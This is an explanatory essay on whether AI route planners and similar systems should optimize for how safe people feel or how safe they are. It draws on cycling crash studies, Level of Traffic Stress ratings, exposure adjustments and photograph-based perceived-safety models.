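# Whether AI systems should optimize for people feeling safe or being safe

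## What feeling safe and being safe mean, and why AI systems face the choice

Felt safety is how safe a person believes or senses a situation to be. Objective risk is the harm one should expect from the situation, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Software now affects both when it picks walking and cycling routes, drives taxis, answers medical questions and suggests diagnoses to doctors. Its developers have to choose, deliberately or by default, whether success means that people feel safer or that they come to less harm. The two usually go together, but when they don't, they can call for opposite instructions.

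A cycling route planner might have to choose between two routes across a city. One follows quiet streets with a 30 km/h limit and crosses several faster roads, while the other runs on a cycle track beside a main road. Many riders would probably find the first one calmer. *Crash risk and subjective risk perception during urban cycling* (von Stülpnagel, Petinaud and Lißner, 2022) compared crashes with the danger reports that cyclists had filed in a crowd-sourcing project, adjusting both for how many people cycle in each place. It found that quiet streets that cross faster ones are among the places where cyclists underestimate the danger. Streets with cycle tracks or lanes had lower rates of both crashes and danger reports than streets without them. So a planner that optimizes for comfort might choose the quiet streets, while one that optimizes for fewer injuries might choose the track. Only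 crash data can settle which route is safer in a given city.

### Risk as arithmetic

In system safety, the engineering discipline that grew up around nuclear power and aviation, risk usually means a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, as Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk of What?*. A system counts as safe when that risk is acceptable, so the word has never meant "free of risk". Bringing in exposure, the amount of the risky activity that takes place, gives a total:

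expected harm = exposure × probability × severity

Probability here is per unit of exposure, such as per kilometre ridden. When several kinds of harm are possible, one calculates the product for each and adds them up.

In an invented example, riders cover 2 million kilometres a year between the two districts. A minor crash takes away 3 days of normal life, and a serious one takes away 200. The quiet streets have 10 minor crashes and 2 serious ones per million kilometres, so the expected harm is 2 × (10 × 3 + 2 × 200) = 860 days a year. The track has 20 minor crashes and 1 serious one per million kilometres, so the expected harm is 2 × (20 × 3 + 1 × 200) = 520 days a year. The track has more crashes, 42 a year against 24, but about 40% less expected harm.

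Real crashes have followed the same pattern as the made-up numbers. New York began redesigning intersections in 2014, expecting more minor crashes and fewer deadly ones. In the first years, total crashes and injuries rose and deaths fell, as the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin recounts in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*.

Crash counts mislead just as badly when they leave out exposure, such as the number of cyclists or the miles driven. In the crash data that von Stülpnagel, Petinaud and Lißner used, cycle lanes and tracks seemed to do little good until the counts were adjusted for the number of cyclists. Slotkin has the same complaint about driverless cars in the United States, where a federal order requires operators to report crashes but not miles driven.

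The formula does not include how anyone feels. Fearnley and colleagues would partly change that by having safety assessments of AI count psychological harm, both emotional and cognitive, in its own right and not only when it leads to a physical accident. They have in mind cases such as manipulation and toxic content from chatbots, which are very different from unease on a dark street. Still, if we accept their view, fear is itself a harm, and a calming route does some good even when it prevents no injury. A designer would then have to weigh that good against any injuries the calming route adds.

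### Where the feeling and the risk agree

The perception gap is the difference between how safe people feel and how safe the objective risk warrants feeling. People can feel safer or less safe than they should. The gap is hard to measure because felt safety is recorded as ratings, reports, body signals or choices, none of which shares a unit with days lost to injury. Researchers can instead check whether fear and harm rise and fall in the same places. In *Exploring the relationship between cyclists' perceived unsafety, crash risk, and exposure*, Uijtdewilligen, Ulak and colleagues (2025) compared the probability that a cyclist calls a stretch of road unsafe with the probability of a bicycle crash there, using the four largest Dutch cities. The two rose together, but as streets filled with cyclists, perceived danger rose faster than crash risk. In *Bridging the gap*, Costa, Marques and colleagues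 (2025) reviewed the wider cycling literature and found that perceived and objective risk agree in some contexts but not in others.

So there are four combinations, and everyday travel supplies an example of each.

| | Objective risk is low | Objective risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels safe** | A cycle track beside a 50 km/h road | A painted crossing on a busy multilane road |
| **Feels unsafe** | A scheduled flight | Cycling on a fast road with no cycle lane |

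The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005) compared five years of pedestrian crashes at 1,000 painted crossings in the United States with crashes at 1,000 matched unmarked ones, all without signals or stop signs. On two-lane roads, the paint made no difference to the crash rate. On multilane roads with more than about 12,000 vehicles a day, crossings with paint and no other improvement had a higher crash rate than unmarked ones. A comparison of crash rates can't establish why, though pedestrians may trust the paint and stop looking.

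For *Cars overtaking cyclists on different urban road types*, von Stülpnagel, Hologa and Riach (2022) showed people pictures of German streets, asked how safely they expected cars to pass them, and recorded actual passing distances with a sensor on a bicycle. In 30 km/h zones, people expected safer passing on streets with a bike lane or similar provision, but cars passed closer there than on streets without any. On tracks beside 50 km/h roads, people expected safer passing and cars did leave more room. The study measured passing distances rather than crashes, so it is evidence about one part of the risk.

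People can also feel less safe than they are, and flying is the standard example. Schneier (2008) wrote in *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* that cars killed some 40,000 people a year in the United States while aircraft killed only hundreds worldwide, and that people who know this can still be more afraid of flying. These totals don't account for how much people travel by each, but flying is also safer per kilometre travelled.

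### Why the feeling goes wrong

Security technologist Bruce Schneier gave the distinction its best-known form in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008). He argued that security is both a feeling and a reality, and that English confusingly uses one word for both. In his view, the feeling matches the reality most of the time, but people make most of their choices based on the feeling, even when it doesn't match.

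Psychologists have a fair idea of what makes people's sense of safety differ from their actual safety. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviewed studies that asked people to judge long lists of hazards. People distinguished the hazards mainly by two qualities. One was dread, which includes lack of control, the chance of catastrophe and fatal consequences. The other was how unknown a hazard seemed, meaning that it was new, invisible or slow to take effect. Lay people's estimates of risk followed dread closely, whereas experts' estimates followed the number of deaths a year.

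The common errors Schneier collected fit this well. Most people are less afraid when driving than when sitting beside the driver, because they feel some control at the wheel. Familiarity also reduces fear. New Yorkers were extremely afraid of West Nile virus when it appeared in 1999 and much less so two years later, although it was still making people ill. Cyclists are much more likely to suffer a severe injury in a crash that involves no motor vehicle, yet they also seem to underestimate that kind of crash, according to *The perception of bicycle crashes with and without motor vehicles*, a questionnaire study of middle-aged and older riders.

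People also judge by what they can see. Hospital patients can't observe the quality of an operation, but they can see a used bandage on the floor, and Slotkin reports that such details damage trust more often than clinical errors do. Cyclists mostly see what is in front of them. Monash University's *Cyclists feel safer than they really are on busy streets, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which 72 cyclists rode a stationary bicycle in virtual reality while monitors recorded their brain activity. Riders felt relief just after a car had overtaken them, while the risk from the vehicles behind stayed high. Greenery, detailed buildings and a sense of enclosure widened this gap between feeling and risk. The experiment measured risk as the calculated time until a simulated vehicle would hit the rider if neither changed course, so the result isn't based on real crashes.

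Experience corrects such errors for common harms, but it may not for rare ones. According to Schneier, feeling and reality converge when people have enough good and bad examples to learn from and emotion doesn't interfere too much. Crime figures soon show whether a burglar alarm is useless, but a useless defence against terrorism may go unnoticed if there were no attacks before or after it was introduced. For any single person, serious road injury is closer to the terrorism case. A commuter who rides through a junction twice each working day for ten years makes about 5,000 crossings. If each crossing carries a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, there is a 99.5% chance that the commuter is never seriously injured there and so never learns about the risk that way.

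### What a system optimizes, and what it can count

An AI system optimizes for something when some process keeps adjusting its settings or choosing among its outputs to raise or lower a number, called the optimization target. During training, the target may be the rating that people gave to earlier answers. In a finished product, it may be the score used to rank options. A company can also optimize from outside by keeping whichever version of the product brings more users back.

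In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a walking planner for Manchester and Huddersfield that explicitly optimizes for perceived safety. An AI model describes street photographs in words, and a second program uses the descriptions to rate each place's perceived risk as low, neutral or high. The planner then looks for the route with the smallest weighted length, counting each metre of low-risk street as one metre, neutral as two and high-risk as three. The calculation doesn't include crime or crashes. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and present the scores as signs of perceived safety, not predictions of crime.

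Schneier's essay describes two ways to make people feel more secure: improve their security and hope they notice, or leave it unchanged and hope they don't notice. This exposes a weakness in optimizing for feelings, because a score that measures how safe people feel rewards both equally.

Why would anyone choose such a target, then? Largely because ratings are so much quicker to collect. Suppose a planner's routes lead to one serious injury per million trips, and a new version would halve that. Its makers run the two versions side by side and hold to the usual statistical standard, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of catching one that is. The number of trips each version needs is roughly

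n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two injury probabilities and 7.85 comes from the chosen standard. With one in a million and half of one in a million, n is about 47 million trips for each version. At 10,000 trips a day per version, the test takes almost 13 years, and it ends with about 47 serious injuries on one side and 24 on the other.

Changes in comfort can be detected much sooner than changes in injuries. When Parkinson and colleagues asked people to rate street photographs from 1 to 5, ratings of the same photograph had a standard deviation of about one point. With that spread, detecting a shift of 0.1 points in the average takes about 7.85 × 2 × 1² / 0.1², or 1,570 ratings per version. If one user in ten leaves a rating, the same service collects that many within two days. The chance that a serious injury has happened on either version by then is about 2%.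 A team that releases whichever version rates better can run hundreds of these comparisons before the injury count becomes informative.

The comparison slightly overstates how hard harm is to measure. Very large effects take fewer trips to detect. Slotkin quotes a 94% cut in serious crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over more than 220 million miles, and detecting a cut that large would take about 9 million trips per version at the same starting risk. Engineers can also count frequent events that come before a crash, such as close passes or short times to collision, though these help only as far as they predict injuries. Other harms are harder to count than the formula suggests. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) point to harms such as worsening mental health among workers, which may take much longer to appear than the safety gains from the same technology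 and are harder to quantify.

### What people do with the feeling

If feelings changed nothing else, a comfortable illusion would cost little. The damage, where there is any, comes through behaviour.

People who feel protected may take more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. In the invented example, suppose riders on the track feel so secure that they speed up, and serious crashes rise from 1 to 2 per million kilometres. Expected harm then rises from 520 days to 920, which is more than the 860 days on the quiet streets.

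People may also check less. A rider whose route planner has been right for months stops looking closely at the junctions it picks, and is unprepared when it picks a poor one. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less than its reliability warrants. Researchers usually propose calibrated trust as the remedy, meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

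People may also refuse protection. If half the riders find the main road too frightening and go back to the quiet streets, the track loses half its benefit. In 1974, American regulators required a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The device worked, but drivers found it patronizing, a heavy grocery bag could set it off, and Congress outlawed it within a year. Slotkin concludes from such cases that feeling safe is part of the safety problem, since people aren't protected by measures they reject. That is a good reason to help people feel as safe as they are, but not to make them feel safer than that.

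## How traffic stress is measured and how well it tracks crashes

Planners estimate how stressful a street feels to cyclists from facts they can look up, such as the speed limit and the number of lanes. One common measure, the level of traffic stress (LTS), rates streets from 1 to 4. Maaza Mekuria, Peter Furth and Hilary Nixon proposed it in *Low-Stress Bicycling and Network Connectivity* (Mineta Transportation Institute, 2012). They used "traffic stress" to mean perceived danger together with the other strains of riding close to cars, such as noise and exhaust fumes. LTS therefore estimates how safe a street feels. Planners and route-finding software can use it as a stand-in for actual danger only if the stressful streets are also the ones where cyclists get hurt.

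### Four levels for four kinds of rider

Roger Geller, the bicycle coordinator of Portland, Oregon, had already sorted the city's residents by how much traffic they would put up with. The "strong and fearless", under 1% of the population, will ride almost anywhere. The "enthused and confident" are happy with a bike lane on a busy road. The "interested but concerned" want quiet streets or separate paths, and the "no way, no how" group doesn't want to cycle at all. Mekuria, Furth and Nixon left out the "no way, no how" group, split the "interested but concerned" into children and adults, and gave each remaining group a traffic stress level.

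| Level | Who will tolerate it | A typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most children | A separate path, or a residential street with a 25 mph limit |
| 2 | Most adults | A narrow bike lane beside a single lane of 30 mph traffic |
| 3 | Confident cyclists who still want their own space | A bike lane beside 35 mph traffic |
| 4 | The "strong and fearless" | Sharing the road with cars at 35 mph or more |

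Engineers already had a rating called Bicycle Level of Service. Its developers had people ride a course and rate their comfort, then fitted a formula that grades streets from A to F. But the formula needs traffic counts and lane widths that cities often don't have, and even an expert can't tell a street's grade by looking at it. It's also unclear from a grade of C who would be willing to ride there. Level of Traffic Stress (LTS) replaces the formula with tables in which a person can look up a street's rating.

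### Rating a street

Any path with a physical barrier between bicycles and cars gets level 1 between intersections. The barrier can be a curb, a row of parked cars or a line of flexible posts. For other streets, each factor in the tables sets a minimum level, and the street's rating is the highest of those minimums.

A hypothetical street has one traffic lane in each direction, a 30 mph limit, and a 5-foot bike lane next to an 8-foot parking lane. Vehicles rarely block the bike lane. At the end of the block, the street crosses a six-lane road with a 35 mph limit, and the intersection has no traffic signal.

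| Factor | This street | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lanes per direction | 1 | 1 |
| Width of bike lane plus parking lane | 13 feet | 3 |
| Speed limit | 30 mph | 2 |
| Blocked bike lane | Rarely | 1 |
| Crossing at the end of the block | Six lanes at 35 mph, no signal | 4 |

The street is level 4 because the method uses the highest of the five numbers, not their average of 2.2. That number comes from the crossing at the six-lane road. A refuge island there wouldn't change the rating, but a traffic signal would lower it to level 3, because the method doesn't treat crossings with signals as barriers. It would still be level 3 because 13 feet for parking and the bike lane is too little for a rider to stay clear of both opening car doors and passing traffic. Adding one more foot to the bike lane would then lower the street to level 2, but the speed limit would keep it from reaching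 level 1.

Turn lanes can raise the stress level too. Where a right-turn lane forces the bike lane to shift left, cyclists have to merge across cars that may be moving fast, and the approach is rated at least level 3.

A whole route is likewise rated as stressful as its worst link, on the reasoning that people who won't cross a frightening road still won't cross it after a mile of pleasant streets. Rosemary Lane in San José is a quiet street that crosses Winchester Boulevard, which has six or seven lanes there, a 35 mph limit and no marked crossing. When the researchers rated only the streets, Rosemary Lane counted as a low-stress route across Winchester. When they included the crossing, the blocks next to Winchester rose to level 4 and the route no longer counted as low-stress.

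People also won't go far out of their way. A low-stress route counts as a real option only if it meets one of two conditions:

L_k / L_4 < 1.25, or L_k − L_4 < ⅓ mile

Here L_k is the length of the shortest route that stays at level k or below, and L_4 is that of the shortest route on any street open to bicycles. If the shortest route is 4 miles, the calmer route has to be under 5 miles. The third-of-a-mile allowance matters only on trips shorter than 1⅓ miles, where 25% would be a very small detour. Mekuria, Furth and Nixon based the limit partly on a study in Vancouver, where 90% of cyclists' trips were within 25% of the shortest distance.

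They then rated every street in San José. About 64% of the network's miles were level 1, mostly residential streets, but freeways, creeks and wide roads separated these streets into disconnected areas. Cyclists could make only 4.7% of work trips up to six miles long without going above level 2, and only 16.4% without going above level 3. The researchers thought this could plausibly explain why bicycles had only 0.6% of the city's commuting trips. They also tested a list of 67 improvements, 40 of them at intersections, covering 32 miles in total. These would have raised the share of trips possible without going above level 2 from 4.7% to 12.7%.

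### A scale of tolerance

None of the traffic stress levels was based on crash data. Level 2 mostly copies Dutch design standards, on the argument that they get people to ride. About 80% of the Dutch cycle at least once a week, and women cycle as much as men, whereas men did about 70% of the cycling in the United States.

Dutch standards don't allow crossings without signals on roads of more than two lanes, but Level 2 in the 2012 report allows them on roads of up to five lanes if the speed limit is 30 mph or less. The report acknowledges that such a crossing may be "unpleasant and unsafe (statistically speaking)", but says it won't stop most American adults. Allowing these crossings makes sense in a scale of what people will tolerate, but would be a mistake in a scale of risk.

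The worst-link rule has the same limitation. Tolerance may depend on the worst moment of a trip, but injury risk adds up over the whole trip. In an invented example, one route has ten blocks at level 2, each with 3 serious injuries per 100 million passes. Another has nine blocks at level 1, with 1 injury each, and one block at level 4, with 12. The first route gets an LTS rating of 2 and the second gets a 4, even though the first has 30 injuries per 100 million trips and the second has 21.

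Later versions of LTS have added traffic volume. The 2012 tables used the number of lanes as a substitute, because street databases seldom included traffic counts. A version recently applied in Arizona reserves level 1 for streets with at most two lanes, a speed limit of 25 mph or less and fewer than 750 vehicles a day.

### The levels against crash records

That Arizona research, *Cyclist-Involved Crashes and Level of Traffic Stress* (2025), compared the ratings with seven years of crashes in all the state's metropolitan planning areas. One statistical model predicted the number of cyclist crashes on each stretch of road, and another predicted how severe the cyclist's injuries would be in a crash with a motorist. More stressful roads had more crashes and worse injuries.

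McCahill's *Low-stress roads and bike lanes improve safety, not just comfort* reports that level 1 roads were the safest. Level 2 roads also had fewer crashes, but those crashes were often more severe. Severity rose again at levels 3 and 4, and painted bike lanes reduced it significantly. The order of the levels therefore holds for both parts of expected harm, crash frequency and severity. Still, cities that want most adults to cycle aim for level 2, which seems to protect cyclists less than level 1. A likely reason is that level 2 allows faster cars.

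It isn't surprising that the scale tracks crashes to some extent, since fast traffic and extra lanes both frighten and injure cyclists. McCahill reports that higher speed limits, more lanes and more traffic each added to the risk in Arizona. A harder test is whether the scale also tracks dangers that aren't in the tables.

### Crashes per what?

Ranking streets by crashes without accounting for exposure, the amount of cycling on each street, can put them in the wrong order. A street with 5 crashes a year and 200,000 bicycle trips is two and a half times as dangerous per trip as one with 30 crashes and 3 million trips. The cognitive scientist Rul von Stülpnagel ran into this problem with German 30 km/h zones, which had few crashes partly because they often had few cyclists. He could get cycling volumes for Munich, and the University of Freiburg's *Feel safe, cycle better* (2020) reports that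 they suggested the zones "are probably not as safe as generally assumed".

In Arizona, the lack of cyclist counts probably has the opposite effect. The frequency model predicted crashes per stretch of road. If stressful roads deter cyclists, the risk to each cyclist who uses them is even higher than it appears from the crash numbers. Those cyclists are also likely to be more confident riders, so the risk to an average adult could be higher still. But main roads are often the direct way to shops and jobs, and some may carry many cyclists despite the stress.

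Researchers correct for volume in different ways. Tait, Beecham and colleagues (2022), in *Contraflows and cycling safety*, studied 508 stretches of one-way street in inner London where the authorities had begun to let cyclists ride in both directions. Their data ran from 1998 to 2019, and cycling in London grew enormously in that time. They therefore divided each year's crashes by an index of cycling volume:

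adjusted crashes = recorded crashes / (cycling volume that year / cycling volume in 1998)

If an area had 30 crashes in a year when three times as many people cycled as in 1998, its adjusted count was 10. The index used for this adjustment came from counts of bicycles crossing three rings around London, so it couldn't show whether a particular street had gained more cyclists than its surroundings.

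*Bicycle infrastructure and the incidence rate of crashes with cars* (Garber, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much people cycled across a whole network in Atlanta, which is the denominator of the crash rate. The researchers started with rides recorded on Strava, a fitness app. Only a small share of rides is recorded there, and keen cyclists record more of theirs, so the researchers used 15 automatic counters to estimate the share captured in different places, then scaled up. If Strava had 50 rides on a street and captured an estimated 10%, they would estimate 500 rides in total.

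They also had to decide whether to divide by distance or by intersections. Between intersections, streets with protected lanes had about half the crash rate of streets with no bicycle facilities. Per intersection entered, the rate was about three times as high. With only 124 crashes in total, the uncertainty was very large, and either result could be due to chance. But the two denominators can easily give opposite verdicts on the same lane. Suppose an ordinary street has 1 crash per million kilometres between intersections and 0.5 per million intersection entries. With Atlanta's ratios, the protected lane would have 0.5 and 1.5. If there are J intersections per kilometre, the totals are

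ordinary street: 1 + 0.5 × J
protected lane: 0.5 + 1.5 × J

The protected lane then has fewer crashes only where intersections are more than 2 kilometres apart. With five intersections per kilometre, as in many city centres, it would have 8 crashes per million kilometres, compared with 3.5. The baseline is invented and Atlanta's ratios are rough, but the example shows why a crash rate per kilometre from a riverside path can't be applied to a downtown street.

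Official crash counts also miss many solo crashes, because a cyclist who slips on a wet corner has little reason to call the police. In Barcelona's official records for 2020 to 2023, 14% of the cyclists injured on bike lanes had crashed alone, but solo crashes make up a much larger share of the injuries treated in emergency departments. Tait and colleagues left out solo crashes because of this underreporting. Studies that compare traffic stress with official records are therefore comparing it mostly with collisions with cars. Because traffic stress is about cars, it will seem to track crashes better than it would if every injury were counted.

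### Protected lanes that cross driveways

In the United States, the ratings and the injuries may differ most on protected bike lanes. These lanes make cyclists feel safer and encourage more people to ride, and the 2012 tables rate them all level 1 between intersections. *Not all protected bike lanes are the same* (Cicchino, McCarthy and colleagues, 2020) tested how well they protect people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, led the study.

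The researchers recruited 604 adults who had come to emergency departments in Washington, New York and Portland after a cycling crash or fall. For each patient, they compared the crash site with a random point on the same trip. If a street feature is unrelated to crashes, it should appear about as often at the random points as at the crash sites. This design, called case-crossover, avoids the denominator problem because every rider passed the comparison point on that trip. It also largely cancels out differences in skill or caution between riders.

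The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, 0.5 means half the odds of a crash and 2 means double. The first five rows compare each kind of route with a major road that has no bicycle facilities. The last three compare places with and without the feature.

| Place | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Treatment in the 2012 LTS tables |
|---|---|---|
| Protected lane with tall barriers, or raised and set apart | 0.10 (0.01–0.95) | Level 1 |
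| Local road, no bicycle facilities or traffic calming | 0.39 (0.23–0.65) | Usually level 1 or 2 |
| Painted bike lane | 0.53 (0.33–0.86) | Level 1 to 4 |
| One-way protected lane with posts, parked cars or a low curb | 1.19 (0.46–3.10) | Level 1 |
| Two-way protected lane with posts, parked cars or a low curb | 11.38 (1.40–92.57) | Level 1 |
| Downhill slope | 1.92 (1.38–2.66) | Not included |
| Path temporarily blocked | 2.23 (1.46–3.39) | At least level 3 if a bike lane is often blocked |
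| Streetcar or train tracks | 26.65 (3.23–220.17) | Not included |

Level 1 thus covers both the route with the lowest odds ratio among the five and the route with the highest. In the tables, the rating depends on whether there is a barrier, but injuries seem to depend more on how often something crosses the lane. IIHS's *Some protected bike lanes leave cyclists vulnerable to injury* (2019) describes the worst case, a two-way lane on 15th Street in Washington with posts and parked cars beside it. Five streets and four alleys or driveways cross it in about two-thirds of a mile, roughly one every 120 metres. A driver turning across the lane has to watch for oncoming cars and for bicycles from both directions. Pedestrians also sometimes step into such lanes, and cyclists swerve and fall.

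That one lane accounts for most of the 11.38, and the interval, from 1.4 to 93, is too wide to show the true size of the effect. *Are Two-way Bike Lanes Really More Dangerous?* (Nello-Deakin, 2025) found a slightly lower injury rate on Barcelona's two-way lanes than on its one-way lanes, with 0.29 injured cyclists per 100,000 kilometres ridden against 0.35. Nello-Deakin suspects that location explains the difference, because many of the one-way lanes are in the busy centre. Still, the result doesn't support the city's decision to stop building two-way lanes after they got a reputation for being dangerous. It seems more likely that closely spaced crossings make a lane dangerous, and that two-way riding makes those crossings worse, than that two-way lanes are dangerous everywhere.

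The emergency-department study also gave a sprained wrist the same weight as a broken hip. Most of the injuries were minor, and nobody died. Cars that hit cyclists at driveways are usually turning slowly, while most fatal crashes between cars and cyclists happen away from intersections. Research cited by IIHS found fewer deaths and serious injuries among all road users in cities with more protected lanes. So protected lanes may resemble New York's redesigned intersections, with more injuries but less expected harm. Jessica Cicchino, who led the emergency-department study, cautioned that cyclists on these roads wouldn't necessarily be better off without the separation, since cities tend to put protected lanes on roads that were already dangerous.

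Painted lanes are harder to judge. They had about half the odds of a crash in the emergency-department study, but almost three times the crash rate in Atlanta. The Atlanta study counted only police-reported collisions with cars, while about half of the emergency patients had not collided with a vehicle. Neither study could fully account for the kinds of road where cities paint lanes.

### Quiet streets and riding against traffic

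The 2012 tables would give level 1 to a residential street with a 30 km/h (about 19 mph) limit, and also to a crossing without signals where that street meets a two-lane road with a 30 mph (roughly 50 km/h) limit. These ratings would make the route look ideal for a child, yet cyclists underestimated the risk at such junctions in the crash study by von Stülpnagel and colleagues. The crossing lasts only a few seconds, so how safe the trip feels depends mostly on the quiet street. But a driver on the faster road has less time to notice a bicycle coming out of a side street.

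The same study found that cyclists underestimate the risk on cycleways that run against the direction of the cars. In the London study, the crash rate didn't change when one-way streets opened to cyclists in both directions, and cyclists going against the traffic had the same crash rate as those going with it. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. The German study compared danger reports with crashes, and a cycleway can have an ordinary crash rate but fewer danger reports than that rate would justify. The streets differed too, since a one-way street that admits cyclists in both directions needn't have a separate cycleway. Tait and colleagues also found that being within 10 metres of an intersection doubled the crash rate.

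Von Stülpnagel's other work is easy to misread for similar reasons. *Risk perception during urban cycling* (2018), by von Stülpnagel and Krukar, tested whether citizens' danger reports are a fair measure of fear. In virtual reality headsets, 39 people viewed locations in Munich and Freiburg and rated how risky it would be to cycle there. Their ratings correlated with how serious the reports sounded and how many other people had endorsed them. The participants were mostly students, but the result supports using such reports as a measure of felt safety. The study on overtaking cars measured only passing distances. It covered 385 cyclists and 632 manoeuvres at 73 places, according to the University of Freiburg. Neither study provides a crash rate for riding against traffic, so neither shows whether it is dangerous.

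### Tram stops, rails and falls

Many bicycle crashes in Freiburg happen around tram stops, where cyclists don't feel particularly threatened. Von Stülpnagel told the university's magazine that he couldn't satisfactorily explain either the crashes or the lack of fear. Rails may be part of the explanation, given the odds ratio of almost 27 for streetcar and train tracks in the American study. A narrow tyre can drop into the groove beside a rail or slide on wet steel even when no tram is nearby.

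In a test with 18 people wearing eye-tracking glasses, he also found that wide-open views made cyclists uneasy because they had to look in so many directions, while a wall that blocked one side reassured them. A blocked view should make a place more dangerous, but most riders also slowed down, which may offset some of the danger.

Falls are the largest category of crash that people misjudge. About 80% of serious cycling injuries in the Netherlands and Belgium don't involve a motor vehicle, but 60% of the cyclists surveyed for *The perception of bicycle crashes with and without motor vehicles* thought that collisions with motor vehicles put the most cyclists in hospital. In Brussels and Wallonia, where few people cycle and cars are harder to avoid, the figure was between 71% and 78%. A small majority of Dutch cyclists answered correctly. The survey offered two answers that didn't involve a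 motor vehicle and one that did, which if anything should have made people more likely to choose the correct answer.

Solo crashes have also more than doubled in Germany over 15 years, according to insurers' research that the bicycle industry association ZIV quotes in *single-bicycle accidents*, and many more go unreported. Separate paths don't remove this risk. *BikeMaps.org*, a paper about a website for mapping collisions and near misses, points out that cyclists think paths shared with pedestrians are safer than they are. The 2012 tables put these paths at level 1 as well.

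Cyclists still have good reason to fear cars. Motor vehicles are involved in a small majority of cyclist deaths in the Netherlands, but only about a sixth of serious injuries. Someone who cares mainly about not being killed can reasonably accept a few more minor injuries in exchange for distance from traffic.

### Crowded tracks that feel worse than they are

When more people cycle, crashes usually increase by less than the number of cyclists does, which researchers call safety in numbers. If cycling quadruples and crashes only double, the risk to each rider halves. Drivers probably get used to looking out for bicycles. For solo falls, *An international review of the frequency of single-bicycle crashes (SBCs)* suggests that more cautious people may ride in places where cycling is common, which would lower the average risk without making anyone safer.

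Uijtdewilligen and colleagues saw signs of safety in numbers in their data from Dutch cities. As the number of cyclists grew, crash risk at first stayed relatively low while perceived danger rose faster. Crash risk then climbed more steeply on the busiest streets. More motor traffic also raised both crash risk and perceived danger, but more gradually.

But the comparison measured crash risk as the chance of any bicycle crash on a stretch of road, which rises with the number of cyclists. If the number of riders doubled, the chance of a crash could nearly double even though each rider was as safe as before. For an individual cyclist on a crowded street, fear probably exceeds the danger by more than the comparison suggests.

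Separated tracks are the clearest case, because they were the safest kind of cycling route in Teun Uijtdewilligen's doctoral research on the same cities, yet cyclists perceived them as the least safe kind when they were crowded. University of Twente's *Increase in cycling accidents and accident risks of cyclists in big cities* reports that crowding bothered older cyclists and women most. Crowding may lead those riders to stop cycling or to move to an emptier street with more cars, where they are in greater danger.

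Fear can also keep crash figures down. Von Stülpnagel and Krukar note that cyclists avoid places they think are dangerous or take extra care there. A feared junction with few crashes may be harmless, or it may be dangerous and have few crashes because everyone brakes. A planner can't tell which from crash figures alone, and reassuring people about a dangerous junction would be a mistake.

### What the misjudged dangers have in common

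Most of the dangers that cyclists underestimate come from cars turning out of driveways, side streets that meet faster roads, rails, or the rider's own loss of balance, rather than from cars driving alongside them. Cyclists notice fast traffic for as long as they ride next to it, but they pass a driveway in a second or two, usually without incident. Falling also feels more controllable than being overtaken.

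LTS inherits this pattern because it was designed to measure what riders will tolerate. Most of its tables concern the speed of passing cars, the number of lanes and the space beside them. The tables also cover intersections, but mainly awkward turn lanes and large roads without signals, which put people off in a way that driveways and tram rails rarely do. Crowded cycle tracks are the exception, since the fear is greater than the danger, but people are still reacting to whatever is moving close to them.

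A route planner meant to reduce injuries could still use the speed and lane data, which track collisions with cars fairly well. It would also need the number of driveways and side streets per kilometre, which direction bicycles cross them, and the location of rails and steep descents. Much of this is already on digital maps. The planner would also have to add up the expected harm along the whole route.

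## AI that chooses routes by how safe a street feels

LTS estimates how a street feels from facts such as its speed limit, while a newer kind of planner uses photographs. People rate how safe the streets in the photographs look, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the planner weighs each street's predicted rating against its length.

### From votes on photographs to a score

The Place Pulse project made this possible in the early 2010s by asking online volunteers to compare pairs of Google Street View images on safety and other qualities. Streetscore (2014) then used simple image features to predict how safe streets looked across 21 American cities. Parkinson and colleagues, who recount this history, report that the second version of Place Pulse collected 1.17 million comparisons of 110,988 images from 56 cities. Each image therefore appeared in about 21 comparisons on average, counting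 all the qualities judged.

A comparison shows only which street won, so the model has to construct a scale. Ito, Terra and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived traffic safety's impact on cycling route choice with street-level images*, explain how one model did this with cyclists' views of Berlin. The model gives each photograph a score s, and part of its training uses this penalty for each pair:

penalty = max(0, s(less safe) − s(safer) + 0.7)

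If the model gives 0.9 to the photograph that people thought safer and 0.5 to the other, the gap is 0.3 short of the required 0.7. The penalty is therefore 0.3, and training adjusts the model to widen the gap. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 bring no penalty because the gap is more than 0.7. After training on thousands of pairs, the model can score streets that nobody has judged. The scores predict which streets people would pick as safer, so a high score for a dangerous street is correct if everyone picks it.

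### A walking planner that works from descriptions

Parkinson and colleagues built a route planner for Manchester and Huddersfield that deals with fear of crime rather than traffic. They argue that recorded crime is a poor guide for walkers, because victims under-report harassment and a street with no reports would count as safe.

The system reduces the AI-written description of each street photograph to six numbers. One measures how positive the wording is, and the other five measure how much it uses words from each of five groups. A classifier then turns these numbers into a risk rating. It was trained on only 49 photographs, which people in another country had rated for fear of crime, and then rated 654,115 street images.

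Because the system stores the descriptions, residents can see the basis for a judgment and dispute it. For one high-risk street, the group containing "city", "empty" and "walking" had a weight of 0.88, while the group containing "graffiti" had 0.09. The stored text also reveals some crude errors. The word groups ignore word order, so the system treats "vegetation blocks visibility" and "vegetation does not block visibility" as almost the same. The positivity score comes from a program trained on consumer reviews, where "quiet" may mean something different than it does to someone walking home at night.

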